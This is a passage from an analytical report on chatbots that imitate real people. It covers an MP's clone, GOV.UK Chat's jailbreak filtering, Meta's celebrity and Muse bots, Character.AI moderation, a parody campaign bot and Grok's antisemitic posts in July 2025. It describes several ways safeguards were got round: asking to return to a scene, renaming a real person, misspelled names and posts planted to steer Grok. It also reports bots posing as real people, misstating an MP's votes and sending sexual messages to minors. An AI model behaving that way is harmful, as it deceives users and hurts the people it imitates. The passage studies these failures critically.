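With a fixed knowledge base, the operator limits retrieval to a chosen set of documents and instructs the model to answer from them or reply that it can't answer. AI Mark's stock reply about its knowledge base probably came from such an instruction. This method makes the model less likely to invent answers, but the right passage may be missing or out of date, and the model may infer more from the passages it finds than they support. AI Mark told PoliticsHome that the Iraq war had damaged public trust in Labour, although Sewards had never spoken publicly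 on Iraq. He explained that the clone was drawing on his policy positions and other responses he had fed it, which means it had extrapolated an opinion and presented it as his. In another reply, it gave the government's funding for trams as "2100000000.0 pounds", which looks like a raw figure from a stored record.

Some of the most useful recent figures on this method come from GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that doesn't imitate a person and answers questions about tax, benefits and visas from official guidance alone. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. The assistant now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, and assessors rate 90% of its answers accurate, up from 76% at the first measurement. If both rates hold for the same questions, it answers about 79% of in-scope questions accurately. The standard is strict, and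 many of the answers rated inaccurate are only incomplete. However, the government team has data scientists and an orderly library of guidance, whereas an MP's speeches and letters are a much messier source.

Filters can stop an obvious provocation before it reaches the model, or an abusive reply before it reaches the caller. They may be simple rules or small language models. Full Fact considers such tools the most effective protection. The Government Digital Service counted 508 jailbreak attempts among about 26,500 questions and reports that its guardrails stopped them all.

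That result is encouraging, but the operator did the counting, and the count would miss any successful attempt that nobody recognised. There were also too few attempts to show that the success rate is zero. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the probability that all 508 fail is (1 − p)^508. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.6%, so the result is compatible with one attempt in 170 succeeding.

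Filters also block harmless text and can slow replies down. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer. Its developers would like to show the beginning of an answer before the model has finished it, but they would have to redesign some of their guardrails, presumably because a filter can't check text the model hasn't written yet. A filter that looks for abuse, sex or crime also won't block a polite sentence for being false, which matters a good deal for an MP.

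The strictest systems match the caller's words to a known question, such as one about a missed bin collection, and return an answer the operator wrote in advance. Users can't get such a system to write a haiku, because it composes nothing. It can still match the wrong question or return an outdated answer. More often it fails because people don't use the expected words, so a caller who complains that the lorry skipped her street may get no answer. The Government Digital Service had a milder form of this problem when users phrased questions in ways that GOV.UK Chat could not answer with confidence, and the team now has it ask a clarifying question. Sewards' final version was close to the strictest systems, since it responded only to key phrases and kept to the material he had supplied.

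Hand-over to a human is meant for requests the chatbot should not handle. AI Mark offered to pass messages to Sewards' team, which is closer to voicemail than to a transfer. When a tester said their landlord was evicting them, it sensibly suggested Citizens Advice and offered to pass the information on. Hand-over fails if the user gives up first, or if the chatbot gives a wrong answer confidently and the user sees no reason to ask for a person. GOV.UK Chat does not yet have hand-over, though its developers plan to connect users with departmental staff.

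Transcript review is the last safeguard. It cannot prevent a fault in the conversation being reviewed, but it shows the operator what the other safeguards missed. Sewards was well placed to do it because he knew his own opinions, saw every reply and could get a fault fixed quickly. But the reviews took up his time and reduced his callers' privacy. According to PC Gamer, Neural Voice's policy allowed it to keep personal information for as long as it thought necessary, and people bring an MP problems that they would not want a start-up to store.

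### What a stricter filter costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people each have one conversation with a clone like AI Mark. One hundred of them want to provoke it, and the other 9,900 have a genuine question. A filter stops 90 of the 100 provocations and wrongly blocks 5% of the genuine conversations, or 495. So 85% of the 585 people it blocks had a genuine question. This happens because genuine users are so numerous that even a low error rate among them produces many errors.

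The operator still has ten provocations to worry about, and one screenshot is enough for a newspaper story. So he tightens the filter until it stops 99% of provocations, but it then also blocks 20% of genuine conversations. The tighter filter stops nine more provocations and blocks another 1,485 genuine conversations, or 165 for each extra provocation stopped.

| Invented scenario, 10,000 conversations | Provocations that get through | Genuine callers blocked |
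|---|---|---|
| 100 provocations, ordinary filter | 10 | 495 |
| 100 provocations, strict filter | 1 | 1,980 |
| 5,000 provocations, ordinary filter | 500 | 250 |
| 5,000 provocations, strict filter | 50 | 1,000 |

The lower half of the table is probably a better guide to AI Mark's first weeks, because so much of its traffic came from social media. When half the callers are provocateurs, the ordinary filter lets 500 provocations through. The strict filter stops 450 of those but blocks 750 more genuine callers, fewer than two for each provocation stopped, which an anxious MP might well accept. But the social media crowd soon loses interest. The constituents who remain then face a filter that he set for the crowd, and the number of genuine callers blocked for each provocation stopped rises back towards 165.

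A filter that was better at telling the two groups apart would reduce both kinds of error, so the trade-off is not fixed. To improve the filter, somebody has to review the wrongly blocked conversations, adjust the rules and test again. Sewards did not want to give his caseworkers that job, and tightening the limits was much quicker.

It also left him with a clone that took more time to supervise than it saved. If reading a transcript takes one minute, 10,000 of them take 167 hours. If each conversation that replaces an email saves his office ten minutes, 1,000 conversations must replace emails to make up for the reading. That was unlikely with an audience largely from social media, and even less likely once AI Mark responded only to key phrases. Reading one transcript in 20 would have cut the work to about eight hours, but Sewards read them all so as not to miss a constituent's question,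 and reading them all is hard to avoid when a clone takes messages. He told the debate that the clone had created far more work for him. In PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*, the Labour MP Charlotte Nichols raised the same objection, saying that having staff check everything AI produces "sounds like more work, not less."

### Distress, mistaken identity and trust

Critics also raised objections that a better filter would not have addressed. Victoria Honeyman, a lecturer in British politics at the University of Leeds, told the BBC that people with "emotionally wrought problems" might be more upset if they had to go through a bot first, even briefly. Susan Oman, who lectures on data, AI and society at the University of Sheffield, warned that some people, particularly older ones, do not realise they are talking to a bot and can find the experience distressing.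 NDTV's *UK's First Virtual MP* relays both lecturers' comments.

Oman was describing AI in public services generally, but AI Mark's greeting did little to ease the concern. According to Miller, it introduced itself as "AI Mark Sewards, Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley", in a voice very much like his. A caller who missed the word "AI" could think she had reached her MP. The website's cartoon of Sewards was a clue, but it didn't help anyone who could not see the screen well.

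The critics also had a broader worry about trust. In University of Sheffield's *Will Artificial Intelligence weaken trust in politicians*, Oman says that an MP who tries to be more present may make constituents feel less listened to. Samuel James Jackson, a former Liberal Democrat candidate and so a political opponent, went further in Lib Dem Voice's *AI Chatbots should not play a role in our parliamentary democracy*, fearing that an MP could use a chatbot to deflect concerns that he or his party would rather not address. Nothing suggests that Sewards did this. But when Newsflare's tester asked AI Mark for his opinion on small boats crossing the Channel, a difficult issue for Labour, it replied that the information was not in its knowledge base. The tester could not tell whether the cause was a gap in the documents, a safety rule or a political choice.

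Sewards replied that AI Mark could never replace his other work and only gave people one more way to reach him. He compared it to a clever voicemail for when his office was closed. He also argued that the only way to find out what the technology could do was to "dip your toe in the water". Smith defended AI Mark by telling Euronews (2025) that most people do not know their MP's name, let alone what the MP stands for.

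The voicemail comparison is fair for someone reporting a broken streetlight at eleven at night, who would otherwise get no answer until morning. It is weaker for a caller in distress, who may expect more from a voice that replies than from a recorded message. Honeyman acknowledged that the chatbot might work well with adaptations. The defence lacks evidence of benefit, however. Sewards writes that some constituents used AI Mark and that it answered questions about potholes, streetlights and housing, but he doesn't say how many people it helped.

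### A polite answer that was wrong

When a reporter for the newspaper Metro asked AI Mark about Sewards' support for cutting Universal Credit, a state benefit, it claimed that he had opposed the cut. He had voted for it, according to the business magazine Raconteur, which relays Metro's exchange. The vote was presumably on the bill that, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment Bill* (2025), the House of Commons passed on 9 July 2025, less than four weeks before the launch.

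The knowledge base may have lacked a record of the vote, in which case the model filled the gap with a view a Labour MP might plausibly hold. The bill's history allows another explanation. Left Foot Forward's *Here's how MPs voted on the Universal Credit Bill* (2025) explains that ministers first planned to make a disability benefit harder to get, then dropped the change for existing claimants and postponed it for new ones after opposition from MPs, many of them Labour. If Sewards had expressed doubts about the first plan in a letter, and Neural Voice had added that letter to the knowledge base, AI Mark could have treated it as his final position.

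In the December debate, Sewards said that people could exploit AI Mark to say things that were not true. The Metro exchange, at least as Raconteur reports it, does not fit this description, because where an MP stands on a benefit cut is an ordinary question for a constituent to ask.

A clone that abused a caller in distress would do more harm in that one conversation than a clone that misstated how the MP voted. Human caseworkers also make mistakes about policy, and an MP can correct them with a letter, but only if somebody notices. Anyone can see that a dating profile for a married MP is absurd, but a constituent who is wrongly told that her MP opposed a cut has no obvious reason to doubt it, and she may later vote for him because of it. If she left no contact details, he could not correct the error even after reading the transcript.

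False answers are also likely to be much more common than scandalous ones. In the first invented scenario, ten provocations and 9,405 genuine conversations get past the filter. If 10% of the genuine conversations contain an inaccurate or incomplete answer, as in GOV.UK Chat's results, that makes about 940. Most would be harmless omissions and few would concern the MP's votes, but a filter for offensive language would catch none of them. Voters judge an MP partly on his record, so a false but polite answer is probably the worse failure overall, even though an outrageous one would do more immediate damage.

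It is also one of the easier failures to prevent. An MP's votes are public and few enough for somebody to check each one. The operator could store every vote with a one-sentence explanation that the MP has approved, and return that text word for word whenever a caller asks. If the MP has taken no public position on a subject, as with Sewards on Iraq, the clone could tell the caller so and offer to take a message. This is close to the rigid design that Sewards ended up with, which would have been the right one from the start for questions about his record.

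## Chatbots of real people made without their consent

Taylor Swift did not ask for a chatbot of herself, unlike Mark Sewards, who asked for his clone and could switch it off when it became a burden. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of flirtatious chatbots of Swift and other stars on Meta's platforms. A Meta employee had made at least three of them. A person in Swift's position has no contract with the operator, can't read what the bot tells people, and may not know that it exists. Meta had more power over these bots than most operators do, because it was also the model developer and the hosting platform.

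### Licensed voices

Meta's trouble with chatbots that imitate celebrities began with some who had agreed to be imitated. The company signed deals worth up to seven figures for the right to use the voices of celebrities such as the actors Kristen Bell and Judi Dench and the wrestler John Cena. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), Meta assured them that it would not use their voices in sexually explicit conversations. The newspaper's reporters then held hundreds of test conversations over several months and found that bots with the licensed voices talked about sex as readily as Meta's other bots. One using Cena's voice did so with a tester who had said she was 14. When asked, some bots also played characters the actors had portrayed, including Bell's princess in *Frozen*, and described romantic encounters in those roles. Disney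 demanded that Meta stop.

If Meta's system used a separate speech model, as the imaginary councillor's clone did, the company could keep its promise to Cena only by controlling the text or by dropping his voice when the text became sexual. But Meta had been loosening its control of the text. At a hacking conference in 2023, its chatbot was much harder to provoke than its rivals, but also duller. Product managers later told staff that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious, and the company exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. A spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. The bots still often refused explicit requests, but testers could regularly get around the refusals by asking to return to the previous scene.

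Meta's red teaming had already found the fault. One employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even with a user who said he was 13. Product leaders said they were comfortable with the balance they had struck.

A Meta spokesman called the newspaper's use of the product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The company still barred accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with its main assistant and sharply reduced explicit talk in the licensed voices. The second change suggests it could have set stricter limits for those voices from the start.

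Consent to an imitation leaves many questions unsettled, even about conversations that aren't sexual. When Meta launched its first licensed characters in 2023, Fortune (2023) pointed out that stopping a character from mentioning certain brands could conflict with the real star's business interests.

### Stars who had agreed to nothing

The chatbots in the Reuters investigation were all available on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Over several weeks of testing, they often insisted that they were the real actors and singers, routinely made sexual advances and often proposed meeting. When asked for intimate pictures, the bots of adults produced photorealistic images of the stars in bathtubs or lingerie. Meta had also let users publish bots of child celebrities.

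Users had built many of these characters with Meta's tool. The employee, a product leader in the company's generative AI division, had made two "parody" bots of Swift and another of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said she had created her bots for product testing. However, the bots' counters showed that users had interacted with them more than 10 million times. That figure includes her invented characters as well as the celebrities, but it still seems high for a test.

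Stone accepted that Meta's tools should not have produced the intimate pictures, and blamed poor enforcement of the company's rules against them. In that respect, Meta had failed to control its product. The bots' claims to be the real stars are harder to classify. An internal document on what Meta's chatbots could say did not restrict them from telling users that they were real people or proposing real-life meetings, according to an earlier Reuters report published in The Express Tribune as *Love, lies, and AI*. Meta did forbid "direct impersonation", but Stone said that celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. Some bots broke the rules because they had no such label, but a labelled Swift bot that invited a fan to her tour bus may have complied with them.

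Invitations like that can be dangerous. Reuters had reported the same month that a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems fell and died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot, a variant of a persona the company had created with the influencer Kendall Jenner. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, also worried about the stars' safety, because stalkers already pursue some of them and a bot claiming to be the star could strengthen an obsession.

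A parody label offers little protection. *Sushant Singh Rajput Came Alive As A Meta AI Bot* (Bose and Rebelo, 2025) describes how the Indian fact-checking site BOOM tested a chatbot of Rajput that was properly labelled as a parody. Rajput, a Bollywood actor, died in June 2020, and police and forensic investigators ruled his death a suicide. The bot denied this. It accused his former girlfriend of having him killed, named other people in the film industry, and urged the reporters to start petitions and organise protest marches. It had exchanged 3.7 million messages with users. Its maker, a 19-year-old, had built about a dozen bots. Meta removed this one after BOOM asked about it.

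It isn't clear how much of this the maker had written. People had spread conspiracy theories about Rajput's death online for five years, so a model told only to speak as him might well have repeated them. The bot also offered users ready-made replies, including a call for justice for Rajput. This suggests that the maker wanted the bot to talk this way, though Meta's software may have generated the replies. The cause makes little difference to the woman the bot accused. The parody label does little to protect her either, because a reader who knows that the bot is a parody may still believe what it claims about somebody else.

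### Muse and imitation in private

Several of Meta's changes limited who could talk to its characters. The Wall Street Journal reported that in late 2024 Zuckerberg approved a plan to bar registered teenagers from user-made bots. The Irish Times reported that Meta restricted teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. These limits help teenagers who register with their true age, but they don't help the people the characters imitate, because adults can still use the characters.

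In July 2026, Meta briefly made imitation easier by releasing Muse Image, a feature that let people generate pictures from other users' public Instagram accounts. The feature included those accounts automatically, and Meta withdrew it after three days of complaints. On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant for adults that can handle calendars and email. People had downloaded it more than 5 million times by the end of that month, according to Clubic's *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos*.

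On 12 November, Samantha Cole reported in 404 Media that she and Vanniall, an adult performer from New York, had asked Meta's Muse to imitate them. Fans had told Vanniall that they practised conversations with her on chatbots. Infobae's *IA Muse de Meta aceptó un juego de roles inapropiado* (2026) recounts that she posed as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention, and that Muse agreed to play her. It refused only when she told it never to say no, replying that it would not turn a real person into someone who consents to anything sexual.

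Vanniall then suggested a character "inspired" by her, called Vee. Muse answered that it could invent someone with similar general traits, but could not rename Vanniall and keep her identity. It then did so anyway, using public photographs to generate images that closely resembled her, including a pendant in which she had carried her dead kitten's ashes. Within a few messages, Vee was flirting insistently, and the conversation turned to a sexual encounter at the convention stand.

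Cole repeated the test on a new account that held almost no information about her. Muse became explicit after a few prompts and never mentioned the difference between a character inspired by a real person and a copy of that person. It also made a picture of her from a photograph on her publisher's website, but it refused to make a more explicit one and produced no nudes of Vanniall.

Changing the name worked, probably because a model can state the rule more easily than it can apply it. A face, a hairstyle, a necklace and a convention stand are each harmless details, and they identify Vanniall only in combination. To catch the resemblance, a filter would have to compare the whole character with a real person each time the user added a detail. When Vanniall pointed out the resemblance afterwards, Muse agreed that the role-play had in substance been with her. This is weak evidence that Muse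 had recognised her all along, because chatbots readily accept a user's account of what they have done. The refusal also does not prove that Meta had written a rule about real people. Muse may have objected because of its general training, which could explain why Cole never encountered the objection.

Meta did not comment on these tests in the article. It referred to an earlier statement that Muse is for people over 18, that adult conversations take place in private if the user chooses them, and that the app does not block legal adult behaviour. This doesn't answer Vanniall, because a user cannot consent on her behalf, though it is a reasonable reply to people who object to sexual chatbots as such. Meta also has not explained why Muse produced suggestive pictures of her when WIRED had earlier found that its sexual content was limited to text.

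Muse also makes imitation harder for others to notice. The celebrity bots of 2025 had public pages with a name and a picture, which a star's agent could find and report, whereas Vee existed only in one user's private conversation.

### How a platform polices characters it did not write

Even public chatbots are hard to police on Character.AI, a service where users create characters and talk to them. Its head of trust and safety, Deniz Demir, told the newspaper Metro that users create hundreds of thousands of new characters every day, according to RadarOnline's *Jeffrey Epstein* (2026). If the number is 200,000 and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the company would need about 417 people working eight-hour days to look at every new character once. It therefore relies on automatic checks, and on users to report what those checks miss.

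Character.AI checks bot names against blocklists, which it says it regularly expands. Reporters still found around 20 bots of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in February 2026, with names such as "Jeffrey Epste1n" and "Jeffrey Epsten". If each of the 14 letters in his name had one look-alike, there would be 2^14, or 16,384, ways to write it. Software can also block near matches, but looser matching blocks more harmless characters. A ban on the surname alone would exclude Brian Epstein, who managed the Beatles. A blocklist also works only if somebody has thought to add the name, which is likely for Epstein but not for Vanniall, let alone for a user's classmate.

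A likeness rule prohibits copying a person's face, voice or identity, as well as using their name. To enforce it, a platform can compare an uploaded picture with photographs of known people. This works best for celebrities, because the platform has many pictures of them, and worst for private individuals. Somebody also has to decide which imitations to allow. Meta's exception for parody requires a judgement about each bot, and at least one of its product leaders thought a flirtatious Swift bot counted as parody.

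If the platform doesn't block the character, it can still label it. Reuters found that Meta had failed to label some bots, and the Rajput bot shows that a label may achieve little. The conversation also contradicts the label, because a notice at the top of the screen identifies the bot as an AI while its messages repeatedly claim that it is the real star.

User reports only work if someone who objects to a bot sees it. A user who searches for a romantic Taylor Swift chatbot has little reason to report it. "Bestie Epstein", another Character.AI bot, had logged more than 3,000 conversations by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). It stayed online until a reporter monitoring the site found it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children* reports that the bot kept asking for her secrets after she told it she was a child.

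Moderators can also reject a report that is correct. LBC's *'My outfit, my voice and my mannerisms were stolen'* describes how the influencer Paige Davis found in July 2026 that someone had copied one of her Instagram videos and put an AI-generated face on her body. Thousands of her followers reported it. Meta took the video down after about ten days, restored it the next day, and removed it for good only after she filed an intellectual property claim. Her case involved a video, not a chatbot, but a person who finds a bot of herself on Instagram has to complain to the same company, and few people have thousands of followers to help.

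Removing a character does not stop users from making another like it. On Meta's platforms, they can do so in five steps without writing code. Character.AI took down its Epstein bot and others after an inquiry described in Gazetteer SF's *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, ‘Diddy party’ simulators*, and it removed "Bestie Epstein" after the Bureau's report. In March 2026, the site still had role-play scenes set on Epstein's island, according to Gadget Review's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios*. Teenagers could read the scenes' descriptions, although the company had limited full conversations to adults in October 2025.

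A platform could close most of these gaps by allowing a bot of a real person only if that person has verified it. Parodies and historical figures would need exceptions, and users would try to qualify for them. Some users would leave. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that as the largest services became stricter, banned users moved to others, including dozens of small do-it-yourself sites. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* reports that university researchers looked closely at 30 companion apps and found that 14 let users upload a picture of a real person to shape the companion. They also found almost 150 advertisements on Meta's platforms for avatars that resemble real people. Stricter rules at Meta or Character.AI would still be worthwhile, because a bot that few people can find does less damage than one with millions of messages.

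### What a journalist's test can show

Almost everything known about these bots comes from journalists who were looking for failures. Their tests show that a failure can happen, and often how. Vanniall's test showed that a new name could get around Muse's objection. Cole's showed that the problem was not limited to Vanniall's account or her way of asking. Neither these two tests nor more of the same kind can show how often Muse does this.

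The overall failure rate depends on how often each kind of conversation occurs as well as on how often it goes wrong:

failure rate = sum over all kinds of conversation of (share of that kind × chance of failure in that kind)

A journalist's test gives some evidence of how often a chatbot fails in one kind of conversation, but not of how common such conversations are. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one Muse conversation in 1,000 goes the way Vanniall's did and that half of those end in an imitation. If 5 million users each had one conversation, one in 2,000 would end in an imitation, or 2,500 in total. If only one conversation in 100,000 went the way Vanniall's did, the total would be 25, and her test would have looked the same.

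Journalists also choose which bots to test, and they publish the failures. They never see the imitations that a blocklist stopped. The Wall Street Journal came closest to measuring a rate when it reviewed user-made companions that Meta recommended as popular, and found that the vast majority would take part in sexual scenarios with adults. But it gave no count, and those bots may have become popular because they would do so.

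Meta has the data to calculate a proper rate and has published one figure. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find* reports that sexual content made up 0.02% of the Meta AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days, or one response in 5,000. If such responses were evenly spread, a teenager who received 20 responses a day would see one about every 250 days. But they are probably concentrated among users who ask for them or whose chosen bot steers towards them, so some teenagers could see a great deal of sexual content even if the figure is correct. The figure also depends on what Meta counted as sexual and on whether it knew who was under 18, and it does not measure imitation.

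Meta's complaint that the tests were manufactured is therefore fair as an argument about frequency, but it is a poor defence of the guardrails, which exist partly to stop users who try to get around them. A useful study would draw a random sample of public characters, put the same questions to each, and report the successes along with the failures. Outsiders could do this for public bots if the platform gave them a full list. Only Meta could measure the rate for private role-play in Muse.

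### The Connie Chan chatbot

In August 2026, Scott Wiener's campaign for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress launched ConnieChan.ai, a chatbot that imitated his opponent, Connie Chan. Wiener was a California state senator, and Chan was a member of San Francisco's governing board. The chatbot introduced itself as the first AI trained to say no to everything. It cost $5,000, and two billboards cost another $20,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to replace Pelosi enters the AI group chat* (2026). The campaign disclosed at the bottom of the page that the site was a parody, that Chan had not endorsed it and that the campaign had paid for it.

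The campaign built the bot on Anthropic's Claude and says it gave the bot strict guardrails, which seem to have worked fairly well. When somebody asked about homelessness, the bot said it could not share its record on that subject and steered the user back to its prepared topics, according to SFist's *Scott Wiener Campaign Launches Connie Chan AI Chatbot* (2026). A small number of the operator's staff also reviewed conversations to fix faults and write better material, according to the privacy policy quoted in Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener’s newest tactic*.

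People were offended mostly by the bot's purpose. Asked about housing, it replied in the first person that it was "fine with exploding rents and mass displacement". Wiener's spokesman said that the bot presented only Chan's record. Her votes against housing bills are part of that record, but they don't show that she is content to see people displaced. A leaflet could make the same accusation, but normally in Wiener's name. Chan's spokesman objected to a man putting words in a woman's mouth, and called the words false, with racist and sexist undertones.

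One reply does look like a design fault. Somebody asked the bot whether it was from China, and it joked that its origins were classified under about seventeen committee reviews, then offered its usual topics. Chan was born in Hong Kong. Wiener said that Chan's campaign had flooded the bot with malicious questions and that it had refused them. In a sense it had, but because it stayed in character, its joke about bureaucracy also became a joke about where she came from. A plain refusal outside the character would have avoided this.

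Pelosi, who had endorsed Chan, condemned the chatbot on Thursday 6 August, and the campaign took it offline the next day. Barmann (2026), in *Group of SF Democratic Women Rally to Support Scott Wiener*, reports that some influential local Democrats called the controversy "fake outrage" and organised a rally for Wiener. The OECD's *AI Chatbot in San Francisco Congressional Race Sparks Racism and Sexism Backlash*, an automatically generated database entry, classes the chatbot as an AI incident because of the harm to Chan. The case is hard to describe as a loss of control, even under the senators' broad definition, because apart from the clumsy joke the bot did what its operator had asked, and it went offline as soon as its operator wanted.

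Marjorie had wanted a bot and could say that CarynAI had departed from it, but Chan, Swift and Vanniall had not wanted one at all. In Chin and colleagues' terms, Chan could set the goal that no chatbot should speak as her, but her only means of reaching it was to shame the person who ran the site. Shaming him worked because he was a known politician who needed votes, whereas an anonymous 19-year-old with a dozen bots has much less to lose.

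"Going rogue" describes the harm to these people poorly, because it means acting against the wishes of whoever runs or uses the bot. If Connie Chan's campaign is right, the bot of her did almost exactly what its operator wanted and still wronged her. In Vanniall's test, by contrast, Muse protected her only once, when it refused an instruction from its user.

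## Grok in July 2025, when a change of instructions produced antisemitic posts

Grok is a general chatbot, not an AI clone, but people who run clones can learn an unusual amount from its worst failure, because its operator published the instructions it blamed. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on the social network X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk's company xAI had developed the model, ran the chatbot and owned X, so it had all the technical control that the imaginary councillor lacked. Yet xAI said it had given the model instructions that nobody meant it to have.

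### Sixteen hours on X

X users can tag @grok in a post, and the chatbot replies in public. On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI added instructions to Grok's system prompt over the weekend, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

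At about 11 pm Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that prepares Grok's input. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of retired instructions on how Grok should interpret users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's account.

The next day, a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. It named her as "Cindy Steinberg", claimed she was celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and added an insinuation about her surname (Maginative, 2025). When users asked what it meant, it replied with stereotypes about Jews. Under a post by the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, someone asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem, and Grok named Hitler. Other users got it to write violent rape scenes.

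xAI says that it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. It disabled the bot 16 hours after the update, which would be about 3 pm, so Grok went on posting for at least three hours after the company knew. Text replies stopped first and images somewhat later, while users could still talk to Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI deleted posts, removed the weekend's line about political incorrectness and announced that it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Evidently no effective filter had stood between the model and the public.

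Late on Friday 11 July, xAI apologised for "horrific behavior". It said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new system prompt on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

### What the three lines did

xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see what changes. An engineer keeps the model and a set of X posts fixed, deletes one instruction, generates many replies and counts the hateful ones. She then restores that instruction and deletes the next. She needs many replies because a single harmless one could be luck. She also has to try deleting several lines together, because if either of two lines is enough to cause the trouble, deleting just one will change little.

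xAI did not publish its counts, but it named three instructions as the main causes. One of them read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." A thread on X already influences Grok's reply because it is part of the model's input. Training normally keeps a chatbot's replies calm even when the thread is not, but this instruction made Grok more likely to copy the thread's tone. In principle, Grok could have matched the tone while rejecting the opinion, but that is hard to do when the post is a Nazi joke. Each reply then became part of the thread, adding to the tone that Grok would match in its next reply. xAI found that the instruction made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already triggered, including hate speech.

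Another instruction told Grok to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat what the original post had already said. When people cheer on a hateful post, most human replies join in, and a model trained on such threads can do the same. The ban on repetition probably made things worse, because Grok had to add something new even when agreeing with a post, and in these threads the obvious thing to add was another insult. According to xAI, Grok ignored its "core values" in some circumstances to make a reply engaging.

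The remaining line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". This removed a reason for restraint and specified a type of person to offend. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a reviewer who read them quickly might have expected nothing worse than rude jokes.

Other retired instructions that accompanied them encouraged much the same behavior, though xAI did not list these among the main causes. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces xAI's statement, includes one that called Grok a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" ("based" is internet slang for someone who says what he thinks regardless of disapproval). Ticong (2025), in *Grok's Meltdown*, mentions another that told it to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer to mainstream authority or media.

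### Whether the instructions were enough

xAI emphasised that the update was "independent of the underlying language model", as Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*, reports. That may well be true of the update, which on xAI's account altered code and instructions. It doesn't follow that the model played no part. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was referring to the trained model underneath, and he promised that the next one would be better. If he was right, the instructions brought out something that the model had already learned.

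The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, was very confident that the line about political incorrectness added to Grok's prompt that weekend would not have made ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini produce antisemitic posts, and he thought that xAI had probably fine-tuned the model as well. The programmer Ian Bicking argued that a small change of prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. Neither reported an experiment, and both wrote before xAI disclosed the instructions it had since retired, which were blunter than that line. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI was already trying out its next model on X. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes her view that a real fix would probably require retraining.

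The best evidence for xAI's explanation is that the private version of Grok seems to have behaved normally that day, as Mowshowitz noted. If both versions ran on the same model, the difference must have come from the instructions or from the posts that the public version was reading. But outsiders could not check whether both versions ran on the same model.

The line added to Grok's instructions that weekend was probably not enough by itself to produce the antisemitic posts. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, found the same line (*Grok*, 2025) in the system prompt of Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, but Grok 4 did not produce a similar flood of posts. The comparison is rough because Grok 4 is a different model.

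A better test would run the retired instructions and an ordinary prompt on two models, Grok's and a competitor's, using the same threads. If only Grok's model with the retired instructions produced hateful posts, both the model and the instructions were necessary. xAI could run all four combinations. Outsiders could use the published lines to run the two combinations with the competitor's model, which would at least test Bicking's claim.

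Musk gave a simpler explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. This fits the posts that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into making, but Engadget notes that some of the posts came without such prompting. The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified". In the Steinberg thread, the user had asked who a woman was, and Grok brought up her surname unprompted. Users then pointed out that it had the wrong person. Grok admitted the error several times but kept making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation, according to CBS News. Excessive compliance alone doesn't explain this, because Grok should then have complied with the users who objected too.

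xAI's published account copes better with these posts than Musk's does, because an instruction to be engaging can produce an outrageous reply to a harmless question. Screenshots can also mislead. Mowshowitz warns that posts can contain invisible instructions to Grok, so a reply that looks unprompted may not be. In February 2025, somebody had shown that a post planted on X could make Grok answer anyone who used a certain nonsense word with a haiku.

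Another set of replies is harder for xAI to explain. In these, Grok told users that Jewish executives dominate the big Hollywood studios and that critics connect this with "subversive" themes in films. Mowshowitz places these replies before the worst ones. They seem to date from the holiday weekend, and if so, the update of 7 July cannot have caused them. The retired instructions probably triggered the praise of Hitler, but Grok had already begun to repeat antisemitic claims under instructions that xAI had written on purpose.

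### What xAI had promised in May

xAI had blamed its prompt before. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) gives the examples of a photograph of a dog and a question about a baseball player. When users complained, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject. The next day, it also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, possibly as a side effect of the same change.

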